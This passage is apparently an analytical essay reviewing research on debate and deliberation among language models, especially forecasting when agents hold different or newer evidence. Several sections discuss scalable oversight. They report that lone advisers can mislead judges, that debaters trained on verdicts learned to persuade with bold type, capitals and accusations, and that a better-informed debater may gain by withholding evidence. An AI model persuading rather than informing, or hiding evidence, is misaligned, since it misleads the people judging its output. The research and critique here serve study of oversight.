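Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare. With probability 1, their process reaches the pooled forecast in a single step. In the coin example, if each coin lands heads 51% of the time, a person who sees heads forecasts a 51% chance of a match, and one who sees tails forecasts 49%. The other person can now infer the first person's coin from the forecast, and so knows whether the two match.

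That result is fragile for language models because it depends on telling 51% from 49%, and a model's forecasts can vary far more than that between runs, as they did in Murphy's WorldAtlas example. The theorems also assume that both parties have the same prior, which is nearly true of two copies of one model but may not be true of two models with different training data. In a passage that Econlib quotes, the economists Cowen and Hanson call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows", but they note that Aumann's theorem requires many strong assumptions. A language model's forecast is probably a much rougher summary, but it can still show the direction and approximate strength of the model's evidence.

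### Debate between copies with the same evidence

If both debaters have identical evidence, neither has any new evidence to share. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that debate then doesn't raise an agent's expected accuracy. In their model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and picks each answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself.

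Suppose five identical agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five give the right answer. The expected new weights are then 9 and 6, and the expected probability is 9/15, still 60%. Mathematicians call a quantity like this, whose expected next value equals its current one, a martingale. Individual debates may move towards the right answer or away from it, but the gains and losses cancel out on average.

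The model implies that forecasts get slightly worse on average, because the Brier score penalises large errors more than proportionally. Random drift therefore raises the expected score even when the average probability stays the same, in this example from 0.160 to 0.165 in one round. The total weight also grows from 10 to 15, so each agent becomes harder to move even though it has learned nothing.

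These conclusions follow almost directly from the updating rule. The agents only count answers, so a good argument can't have more influence than a bad one. A real model might correct an arithmetic error in a peer's reasoning, which would raise expected accuracy without any new evidence. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

The experiments suggest that it doesn't happen reliably. Averaged over seven benchmarks, a single Qwen 2.5 7B agent was right 72% of the time. A majority vote of five agents without debate got 77%, and the best of nine debate set-ups got 74%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62%, 72% and 70%. For forecasts, the equivalent of the majority vote would be to average several independent forecasts without debate.

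The evidence that accuracy stays level is less convincing. Choi and colleagues describe the average accuracy of individual agents as essentially flat across rounds, but for Qwen it fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic over five rounds. On arithmetic, the reported accuracy starts at 54% in round 1, although a single agent got 81%. The paper numbers the initial answers as round 0, so round 1 presumably comes after the first exchange. If so, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points in that exchange and was flat only afterwards.

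The theorem shouldn't be applied directly to debaters with different evidence. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not carry over to agents with different beliefs or abilities. An appendix extends it to agents that start with different beliefs but have equal total weight and all see one another's answers. In that case, each agent's belief can be expected to change, while the group average stays the same.

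If each ARC-AGI-3 debater has a total weight of 10, one exchange under this rule moves the debater with older data from 5% to about 8% on average and the one with newer data from 39% to 36%. The average of their forecasts stays at 22%. A rational debater with older data would move to 39%, and its opponent wouldn't move. The average doesn't improve in the extended model because the agents don't consider who has better evidence.

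Choi and colleagues also tested a version in which any agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. In one set-up, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. Nobody could use this rule in practice, since it requires knowing the answer, but the result shows that debate can help a lot if correct agents have more influence than mistaken ones. Citing a source that shows its date might give a model with newer data some of that influence.

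### Whether exchanging numbers can only lose information

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) uses information theory to argue that a closed debate gradually loses information about its evidence. The mutual information between two quantities measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. According to a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, processing a message can't add information about its source, just as a photocopy of a photocopy can't contain more of the original than the first copy did.

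Shin applies this to a debate in which the agents see the evidence once, at the start, and write each new round using only the previous round's answers. The chain is

evidence → first answers → second answers → …,

so the information about the evidence in the group's answers can stay the same or fall, but it can't rise. The theorem also assumes that the agents are copies of one model and that the debate combines their answers symmetrically. Shin argues that using different models wouldn't avoid the limit, but that repeating the evidence in every prompt would.

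In Shin's experiments, debate weakened the link between answers and evidence. On 300 scientific claims, one debate format kept 88% of the accuracy of the set-up without debate, but a score for how well the evidence supported the written reasoning fell by 43%. Human raters barely agreed with one another about how faithful the reasoning was, so it's hard to check that score against human judgement. If the drop in evidence support is real, a rationale from a late round is a poor substitute for the original document.

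The theorem applies to the answers of all the agents taken together, so one agent can still learn a great deal from another. When the agent with older data hears about the July score, its answer contains more information about July than before, even though the pair has learned nothing new.

Li and colleagues overlook this when they use Shin's argument to explain why agents should share rationales. They claim that if agents exchange only numbers, each agent's forecasts form a chain

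own evidence → first forecast → second forecast → …,

so its information about the outcome can only decrease. Their own description of the system contradicts this. In the second round, an agent reads its documents again and sees the other agents' forecasts, which depend on documents it has never had. Its second forecast therefore isn't a function of its first.

The ARC-AGI-3 example shows that the claim is false. Suppose the only extra thing the newer-data party knows is whether a model has scored about 30% by the end of July. If one has, the newer-data party forecasts 39%. If none has, the likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.95 = 0.42 and it forecasts 2%. The older-data party's first forecast is 5% in both cases, so it gives no information about whether a model has reached that score, or about what that implies for December.

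The newer-data party can convey private evidence to the older-data party by sending only its number. The older-data party adopts that number, so its second forecast is 39% or 2%, depending on which it received. The mutual information between its forecast and the outcome rises from 0 to 0.07 bits, about a quarter of its original uncertainty of 0.29 bits, and its expected Brier score improves from 0.048 to 0.038.

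Li and colleagues found that forecasts got worse when they removed the rationales (the next section gives the figures). Numbers can carry information on their own, so the decline must have another cause, possibly the prompts. The researchers told each agent to use only the evidence provided and didn't mention that the other agents had different documents. An agent that sees a peer's 1% forecast without an explanation has little reason to think that the peer knows something it doesn't. A fairer test would be to tell the agents that their documents differ and then compare numbers alone with numbers plus rationales.

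## Experiments with groups of models that hold different evidence

Several examples in the previous section came from InfoDelphi, a system that Li and colleagues built to test whether a group of models forecasts better when its members hold different evidence. Withholding some documents from each member can help because three copies of one model that read the same documents tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging can't remove a mistake that all three share.

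### Dividing documents among three copies of a model

Li and colleagues took 375 yes/no questions from Polymarket, all resolved in September 2025 or later, after the stated cutoffs of the models they used. For each question they collected up to 30 search results and cut each one to 500 characters. Every method they compared used this fixed collection, so none could gain by searching better. InfoDelphi handles a question in three steps:

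1. A keyword-matching formula called BM25 ranks the documents by relevance to the question. All three agents get the top half, and the system deals out the rest in turn. With 30 documents, each agent reads 15 shared ones and 5 private ones.
2. The agents forecast, read one another's forecasts and rationales, and forecast again.
3. The system averages the three final forecasts in log odds. It weights each forecast by the size of its own log odds, so a forecast of 95% counts for much more than one of 60%.

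The main results use GPT-5.4-mini. Rows two to seven of the table each show the full method with one feature changed, and the last three rows show other methods.

| Version | Brier score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| No deliberation | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Third round added | 0.196 | 75.7% |
| All evidence shared | 0.193 | 75.7% |
| Forecasts exchanged without rationales | 0.211 | 70.4% |
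| Simple average of the final forecasts | 0.196 | 74.9% |
| Documents divided at random | 0.188 | 76.2% |
| Standard debate, all evidence shared | 0.202 | 73.9% |
| One agent with all the evidence, reasoning step by step | 0.216 | 69.9% |
| One agent with no evidence | 0.201 | 66.7% |

Deliberation improved the score by 0.028, but a third round undid most of that improvement. Without rationales, the group did slightly worse than with no exchange at all. Sharing all the evidence worsened the score by 0.015. Of these results, only the last bears on information asymmetry, because the agents are copies of one model and differ only in what they have read.

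Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a gain. They treat each agent's error as a mixture,

error = ρ × (error from shared evidence) + (1 − ρ) × (error from private evidence),

where ρ is the fraction of the evidence that everyone gets. If the shared and private errors are all independent and equally variable, the correlation between two agents' errors is

ρ² / (ρ² + (1 − ρ)²).

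The correlation between agents' errors is 1 when all the evidence is shared and 0.5 when half of it is, and averaging works better when errors are less correlated. But under the same formula, a single agent's error variance is proportional to ρ² + (1 − ρ)², which falls from 1 to 0.5 when half the evidence becomes private. This amounts to assuming that an agent forecasts better on its own after losing some of its documents, and part of the predicted gain comes from that assumption.

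### How much the private evidence adds

The advantage of private evidence is less certain than the headline scores make it appear. In three repeated runs with what appears to be the same model, the full method averaged 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009. The headline run, which every comparison in the table depends on, was better than usual at 0.178. The version that shares all the evidence scored 0.193, only 0.004 worse than the full method's average. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs of the all-shared version, so its score could also be lucky or unlucky. If it varies as much as the full method does, two single runs would typically differ by about 0.013 by chance.

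The evidence that deliberation itself helps is stronger. In the repeated runs, deliberation improved the average score from 0.208 to 0.189 for this model, from 0.184 to 0.163 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 0.209 to 0.204 for Llama 4 Scout.

The choice of averaging method also affects how useful private evidence looks:

| | Simple average | Weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **All evidence shared** | 0.202 | 0.193 |
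| **Half the evidence private** | 0.196 | 0.178 (0.189 in repeated runs) |

When forecasts are combined with a simple average, private evidence improves the result by 0.006. Li and colleagues report a significant difference between InfoDelphi and standard debate (p = 0.021), but those two methods differ in both respects. They don't report a test of the full method against the version in which all evidence is shared, which would isolate the effect of private evidence.

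The paper's abstract goes further and claims that deliberation loses most of its benefit without information asymmetry. This seems to rest on 0.015 being more than half of 0.028. Supporting the claim would also require the score of a group that shares all its evidence but doesn't deliberate, which the paper doesn't include. The closest substitute is a method that averages five separate forecasts from one model with all the evidence, which scored 0.221. If the all-shared group started near that score, deliberation improved it by about 0.028, as much as it improved the group with private evidence.

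A simpler explanation for any remaining advantage is that each agent reads 20 documents in the full method but 30 in the all-shared version, and more reading seems to hurt on this benchmark. A single agent without documents had a better Brier score than every single-agent method that used them, although three of the five methods with documents answered more questions correctly. The documents apparently made the model overconfident. A control group of three agents that all read the same 20 documents would show whether the benefit comes from different evidence or from less of it.

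Li and colleagues argue that private evidence also protects a group from herding. Deliberation reduced the variance between agents' forecasts by 73% in the full method and by 90% to 92% when every agent had all the evidence. But the reduction was just as large as with shared evidence when the system divided the documents at random, even though those agents also had private evidence. Lasting disagreement is also not clearly a good sign, because agents that have fully explained their evidence to one another should end up with similar forecasts.

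Some of the questions weren't really forecasts, because the documents run almost up to each question's resolution. One question asked whether Ethereum would reach $4,600 between 29 September and 5 October, and the agents already had a figure for that week's highest price, $4,591.44. All three agents ended with a forecast of 2%. The price had briefly crossed $4,600, but none of the retrieved documents recorded it, so discussion could not have corrected the forecasts.

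Another question was whether buyers would commit more than $1.8 billion to the public sale of a cryptocurrency called MegaETH. The first agent initially put the probability at 86%, and the others put it at 12% and 3%. After the exchange, the first agent dropped to 11%, and the group was right. The paper uses this case as its main illustration. Li and colleagues attribute the correction to private documents that gave the exact total of $1.39 billion. However, the first agent had quoted that figure in its own first rationale, so it seems to have reconsidered a fact it already had. The second agent had a page showing that the market had already resolved "no". Sharing such a page is useful, but it spreads a known answer, which is easier than weighing uncertain evidence.

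### Groups of different models

InfoDelphi's agents were all copies of one model. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, varied both the models and the distribution of evidence. They used 202 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters in the second quarter of 2025. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others were three copies of one of these models. Gemini summarised the public comments on each question as three pieces of information. Each group member got one piece in the divided condition and all three in the shared condition.

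Each member forecast alone, then read the others' forecasts and rationales and forecast again. The group's forecast is the median of its three members' forecasts. The table gives the average log loss:

| Group | Information | Before | After | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Three different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
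| Three copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |
| Three copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |

Deliberation among different models cut log loss by about 4%, but the reduction was statistically significant only when the models shared all the information. Deliberation among copies of one model did not reduce it. The one significant result (p = 0.017) is modest evidence, because it came from four tests with no correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence that mixed groups improved more than single-model groups is somewhat stronger. When information was shared, the changes in log loss differed by 0.040, with a standard error of about 0.016 (calculated from the reported standard deviations, treating the groups as independent). When information was divided, the difference was 0.030 with a standard error of about 0.027, which could easily be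 chance.

Schneider and Schramm expected deliberation to help most when each model held different information, since the models could then pool what they knew. They found that it didn't, probably because the information hadn't measurably improved the forecasts even before deliberation. If a fact doesn't help the model that has it, passing it on can't help much either, so the experiment couldn't test pooling.

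The information may still have helped. The mixed groups' individual log loss was 0.038 lower with all three pieces of information than with none, with a standard error of 0.039. The true effect could plausibly be anything from an improvement of 0.11, more than five times the gain from deliberation, to a slight worsening. The same questions recur at every level of information, so comparing results question by question would have been more sensitive, but the analysis doesn't seem to do this.

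In at least one published example, the information given to the models looks useful. The question was whether new US claims for unemployment benefits would exceed 220,000 in the week ending 21 June 2025. One model's information included the figure for three weeks earlier, which was 247,000, the highest in eight months. The second model's information covered layoffs and hiring, and the third's mostly listed the states where claims had risen or fallen. The first model had a large advantage over the other two.

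The scores before deliberation hint at the effect Li and colleagues were looking for. In the mixed groups, individual forecasts had an average log loss of about 0.54 when each model had one piece of information and 0.53 when each had all three. But the group medians were better with divided information, at 0.475 compared with 0.501 for shared information. Having less information apparently made individual forecasts slightly worse but made their errors overlap less, so taking the median helped more. Groups of identical models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Schneider and Schramm didn't test these differences, which are small enough to be noise. If the pattern is real, the benefit comes from combining forecasts based on different evidence and doesn't require deliberation.

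### Getting the evidence into the discussion

Neither forecasting study measured how often agents mentioned the evidence that only they had. Psychologists have studied this in people for decades using tasks called hidden profiles, in which the information everyone shares points to the wrong answer. Suppose a committee of three has to choose between candidate A, who has four strengths, and candidate B, who has three. Every member knows all of B's strengths and the same one of A's. Each member also knows one of A's other three strengths, which the other two members don't know. Each member therefore knows two strengths for A and three for B, although the committee as a whole knows all four of A's.

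Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, argued that groups whose members hold different information often fail to pool it because they tend to discuss what they already have in common. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, divided the evidence much as InfoDelphi does, giving half of it to all three members of a group and splitting the rest evenly among them. The members talked more about the shared half, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decision.

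Language models have the same difficulty. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, mostly for groups of four. In one task, the agents choose whether to evacuate people to North Hill, West City or East Town. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill and that the other two places have supplies or shelter. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and a fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out West City and East Town, which leaves North Hill.

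Across 15 models, groups got 30.1% of the tasks right after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts got 80.7%. On three tasks that the researchers also gave to people, discussion raised human accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3% after discussion, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts.

To find out what was going wrong, Li, Naito and Shirado changed the discussion on 18 of the tasks:

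| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4% | 17% |
| With an extra agent that summarises each round | 24% | 71% |
| Two rounds of facts and objections, then a decision | 80% | 73% |
| Every agent discloses everything at the start | 93% | 98% |

The models could use the evidence once they saw it, so the main problem was getting it into the discussion. On the three original tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised accuracy from 23% to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%. InfoDelphi's prompts did neither, so its agents may have left useful private evidence out of their rationales. If they did, its results understate what private evidence can contribute.

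More capable models were not reliably better at pooling their evidence in a group. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 67% after discussion and 98% when it had all the evidence. But GPT-5 variants did not do much better than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points lower in a group than alone with all the evidence. A debater that reasons well about its own evidence may not ask for what it is missing.

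These tasks probably exaggerate how often models would fail in an ordinary forecasting debate. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of them, and the researchers kept only those that it usually failed when the facts were divided and usually solved when it had all of them. The shared facts are also designed to mislead. The ARC-AGI-3 question is partly similar, since both debaters know April's low scores, which point to "no", and only one knows July's. But the debater who knows the July score can see that it matters without help from its opponent, whereas the agent who knows about the river needs to hear about the dam first.

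Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, tried to fix the problem by having a controller manage the discussion. After each message, every agent reports its probabilities, and the controller checks how much the agents disagree and whether the last message added anything new. It then makes one of four requests:

- It asks the agent that disagrees most to challenge the leading answer.
- It asks that same agent to explain the disagreement.
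- It asks the agent that has spoken least for a relevant fact that nobody has mentioned.
- It asks the agent that has spoken least for the facts that best separate the options.

The best controller, which follows fixed rules, averaged 83% accuracy across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents simply took turns. In tests that removed one request at a time, accuracy fell most when the last request was removed.

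The controller's score and the turn-taking score seem to come from different sets of tasks, because the controllers' reported percentages fit a set of 45 tasks, while the others fit all 65. This difference can't explain the main result, that the controller beat turn-taking. Even if every task the turn-taking groups solved were among those 45, they would have solved only about 39% of them. But the difference could explain why the controller also beat single agents with all the evidence, which averaged 70%. Models still need some capability to benefit from the controller, since the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, reached only 29% with it.

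### Evidence divided by age

InfoDelphi divides documents by relevance, Schneider and Schramm divide comments by content, and the hidden-profile tasks divide facts so that no agent can find the answer alone. None of these experiments gives one member of a group newer evidence than another, and there seems to be no published group forecasting experiment that does. *WorldReasoner* (2026) comes close. It limits agents' search to a simulated forecast date, and in one condition moves the limit to the day before the question resolves. But it compares separate runs of an agent, so agents with different search limits never exchange forecasts. Chang and Chung (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Debate Between LLMs to Improve the Forecasting of Financial Market Indicators*, had Gemini and ChatGPT debate forecasts of 75 market indicators and found that the agreed forecast was more accurate than Gemini's first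 one. They describe the input as political and economic statements from the previous 30 days, and don't mention giving one model newer statements than the other.

Dividing the evidence by age would differ from InfoDelphi's division in ways that could change the results. InfoDelphi gives every agent the documents that best match the question and keeps only the less relevant ones private. In the ARC-AGI-3 debate, the most important document, the July score, is private. InfoDelphi's agents also have equal amounts of private evidence, so it makes sense to treat them equally at the start. With a division by age, one side would usually have most of the private evidence.

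InfoDelphi's confidence weighting could do real harm in that situation. The older-data party forecasts 5% and the newer-data party 39%, or −2.94 and −0.45 in log odds. Weighting each by its size gives the older-data party 87% of the total weight and a pooled forecast of

−(2.94² + 0.45²) / (2.94 + 0.45) = −2.61,

which is a probability of 7%, far below even the simple average of 22%. The older-data party is more extreme only because it hasn't heard about July. Li and colleagues defend the weighting by showing that the most extreme quarter of forecasts was right 95% of the time and the least extreme quarter 63%. But any reasonably calibrated forecaster is right more often when it says 95% than when it says 60%, so this doesn't show that the more extreme agent has better evidence. Deliberation might bring the two parties together before the final average, but the formula is a bad fallback if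 it doesn't.

Schneider and Schramm may have accidentally run a small experiment on the age of models' knowledge. They write that all their models' training cutoffs came before the questions' publication. That fits Claude Sonnet 4.5's "reliable" cutoff of January 2025, but its training data continues, probably more thinly, to July. Some questions, including the one about benefit claims in June, were about events before then. In the mixed groups, Sonnet's training data may therefore have included a few outcomes, or at least some news from the spring, that came too late for GPT-5's September 2024 cutoff.

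If so, part of the apparent benefit of combining different models could come from newer information passing from Sonnet to the others. The all-Sonnet groups did have the lowest log loss, about 0.44 before deliberation, compared with 0.48 for GPT-5 and 0.63 to 0.65 for Gemini. But Sonnet may have been the better forecaster, or it may have had easier questions, since each model's groups answered a different third of them. Schneider and Schramm have published their data, so others could ask Sonnet about each outcome without giving it any documents, remove the questions it answers confidently and correctly, and see whether the mixed groups still gain from deliberation.

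## Who gains from the debate: the better informed or the more capable

A model can gain from a debate when its opponent moves to its forecast, when a judge decides in its favour, or when its forecast scores better once the event resolves. It can gain in the first two ways and still score badly. If newer information did pass from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the other models in Schneider and Schramm's mixed groups, Sonnet could have won every argument without improving its own forecasts.

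### A concession, a verdict and a score

Newer data helps a party win a concession because it supplies facts the opponent can't counter. In the ARC-AGI-3 debate, the party with older data can question what Opus 5's 30.16% implies for December, but it has no July data to set against that result. The same fact helps win a verdict because it makes the opponent's whole case look out of date, including the parts that are still sound. It improves the party's score only if the party gives it the right weight, which the party could have done without a debate.

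With the invented likelihoods used earlier, the correct forecast after the July score is 39%. A newer-data party that already forecasts 39% has an expected Brier score of 0.24 both before and after the debate. Its opponent improves from 0.35 to 0.24 by conceding, and so gets all the gain in accuracy. If a tournament ranks the two against each other, the newer-data party has a reason to withhold the July score.

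Now suppose the newer-data party overreacts to the July score and argues for 95%. The opponent concedes and the judge agrees. Both parties then have an expected Brier score of 0.55, much worse than the 0.35 the opponent would have had if it had ignored July.

Newer evidence made the forecast worse on the tariff question that Karkar and Chopra used to illustrate rumours. The model was 0.85 confident that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% but, after reading the headlines, 0.65 confident that they would. If those figures are probabilities of the chosen answer, its Brier score rose from 0.02 to 0.42. A debater with those headlines could easily have persuaded an opponent and a judge who had only older pages, and made both of their forecasts worse.

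### When only the debaters have read the text

Most research on verdicts comes from work on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a model read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw the arguments but not the story. Debaters could quote from the story, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. For comparison, some judges had only the question, and others questioned a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time.

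| What the judge had | Model judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48% | 60% |
| Lone adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

The judges lacked the story but were meant to be about as capable as the debaters, so this result is about a difference in information rather than capability. When the researchers selected the most persuasive of several drafts, judges became more accurate with two debaters but less accurate with a lone adviser.

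*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, with judges mostly weaker than the debaters. Debate beat a lone adviser on all nine. It clearly beat the judge's unaided answer only on reading tasks where the judge couldn't see the article, and judges that could read the article did better still. On maths, logic and general knowledge, where everyone had the same information, debate helped little or not at all. These experiments are therefore better evidence that debate can pass on hidden facts than that it can make up for weak reasoning.

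In both experiments, each debater had read the whole text, so if one quoted a sentence out of context, the other could quote the next sentence. In the ARC-AGI-3 debate, a debater with April's pages can't do that with an article from July, so the newer-data party is in effect a lone adviser on anything that happened after April.

Relying on a lone adviser is the main weakness identified in this research. When Kenton and colleagues let the adviser choose which answer to defend, the judge was just as convinced when the adviser chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) studied human judges and, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), found that they made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

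### When the judge sees the whole problem but reasons less well

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed the information gap by showing the judge the same problem as the debaters, but kept the gap in capability. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. The same model, acting as a critic, decided whether it agreed, and a weaker judge from the same model family ruled the solution right or wrong. The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

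Adding a critic to the proposer raised the score by 0.07 to 0.16 in three of five pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better at recognising wrong solutions than the judge was on its own, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the other two. When GPT-OSS-20B judged solutions by GPT-OSS-120B, it worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts with only a proposer, but in 16% to 31% with a critic as well. Because the two conditions failed together, we can't tell from these five pairings which matters more.

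The researchers later published a breakdown of the judge's recall, which here means either the share of working solutions it accepted or the share of faulty ones it rejected. The figures don't separate the two, so they are presumably averages of both.

| Debater and critic | Judge | Recall when the critic was right | Recall when the critic was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
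| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

The researchers suspect that the judges mostly copy the critic, but these figures don't fit that explanation well. A judge that always copied the critic would have a recall of 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong. GPT-OSS-20B overruled a mistaken critic more than half the time. The figures also don't show how much of the fall in recall from 0.903 to 0.564 the critic caused, because the critic tends to be wrong on harder problems, where the judge would do worse anyway. Measuring the critic's influence would require the judge's recall on those same problems without a critic.

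This result only partly carries over to forecasting. A judge can trace a program by hand and find the error, but it can't check in July what will happen in December. It can check whether an article reports 30.16%, so the advice to verify the critic's claims still applies to facts. For the step from 30.16% to a forecast of 39%, the judge has to rely on its own reasoning. Recall is also a poor measure for a single forecast, because a well-judged 5% counts as wrong if the event happens.

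A more capable judge needs less help with reasoning. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion one, the critic's benefit shrank from 0.140 to 0.033, because the larger judge found more of the errors by itself. A larger judge would have no such advantage if it lacked a July article reporting Opus 5's score, because it could not work out the score by reasoning.

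Extra rounds of argument made no measurable difference in that study. They did help in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained debaters on the judge's decisions. Adding a rebuttal made a weakened judge nearly as accurate as a stronger judge without one. But training on verdicts alone can teach a model to persuade as well as to inform. The debater also learned to use its rebuttal for bold type, capital letters and accusations against its opponent.

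### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges and weaker AI judges on debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about real but little-known technologies. The researchers arranged for about half the human judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised the share of correct human judgments from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while a lone adviser left it at about 50%.

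The title claims somewhat more than this supports. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92. The judges started below the 50% that guessing would give, so they would also have improved if they had learned nothing and guessed again. Chance could also explain the final score, since 53 out of 92 is close to half. The judges changed their answers in the right direction, but the evidence that they could tell who was right is weaker.

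Results varied among the model judges. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). These models often had the right answer before the debate, so they had less room to improve than the human judges.

### How often a concession is right

In a deliberation, the models have to persuade each other, not a judge. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) measured how often 12 open models give up their own answer for a wrong one that seven peers all endorse. On average, the models switched 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when they reasoned in writing first. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, switched 40.8% of the time, while none of the others exceeded 16.9%.

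A peer's label mattered as well as its answer. Conformity fell to 6.9% when the wrong majority was labelled as coming from another model family and rose to 16.4% when it was labelled as coming from the model's own, although the rise was not statistically significant. A lone peer who gave the right answer didn't reliably help. Across three ways of dividing the participants into groups, conformity to a majority from the model's own group rose to 21.4% when the correct peer came from the other group. A model might therefore underweight a true report of the July score because it came from another company's model.

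If the peers in an experiment are always wrong, every concession is an error, so the experiment can't show whether models concede too readily overall. That requires comparing how often a party yields when the opponent is right with how often it yields when the opponent is wrong. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, provide this comparison for people. Their participants judged claims about COVID-19, then heard from a single GPT-4o adviser, which disagreed with them in some sessions. Carro and colleagues provide the comparison for models. They had groups of model judges discuss a debate and tracked the judges in the minority.

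| Who might concede | Conceded when the other side was right | Conceded when it was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person facing a lone adviser | 74.7% | 50.7% | 1.5 |
| Minority among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.7% | 25.8% | 0.7 |
| Minority among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.6% | 16.5% | 0.5 |
| Minority among three judges from mixed models | 25.8% | 18.7% | 1.4 |
| Minority among seven judges from mixed models | 27.8% | 11.1% | 2.5 |

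The last column is a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a concession indicates who is right. If both sides are equally likely to be right beforehand, a ratio of 1.5 raises the chance that the winner of the argument is right from 50% to only 60%. A concession lowers that chance to 34% among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and raises it to 71% among seven judges drawn from different models.

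The rows for models call for some caution. The researchers planted a true or a false belief in each judge's prompt, so some judges may have kept their beliefs simply because they were following the prompt. The difference between identical and mixed groups is statistically clear only with seven judges, and the mixed groups included other models that may have been more capable than Claude Sonnet 4. When groups of three copies had to agree, minority judges gave way 54% of the time instead of 25%, and the group's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

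Few studies have directly measured weaker models yielding to stronger ones that are wrong. The recall figures above come closest, and they suggest that weaker judges sided with a mistaken stronger critic about half the time. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) studied groups of models of mixed ability and found that debate could lower accuracy even when the stronger models were in the majority. Models often abandoned correct answers after reading a peer's reasoning.

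*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. This resistance protects a stronger model against a mistaken opponent, but could also make it slower to accept a true report from July.

Some apparent concessions have little to do with the opponent. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) gave five copies of GPT-4o the same exam questions and kept the questions on which the copies disagreed. Of 5,200 answers, 3,277 (63%) counted as stable when a copy reconsidered the question alone. Over a third of the answers might therefore have changed without any peer pressure, at least on these difficult questions.

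A model can also concede without adopting the reasoning behind its new answer. *Silent Dissent* (Ni, 2026) used questions that require an intermediate fact and had scripted peers all give an answer that would follow from a different fact. Four models gave in to the peers, but often still had their original intermediate fact in their internal activations. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't. In a forecasting debate, a model that announces 39% might still answer related questions as if it were April, so the announcement is weak evidence that it has updated.

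### When the newer evidence should lose

A debater with newer evidence can still have the weaker argument, because early reports are often wrong in ways that take days to correct. In September 2026, a debater could have cited the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which mixed results from two harnesses. An opponent who knew only the April rules might have been right to ask which harness the question named.

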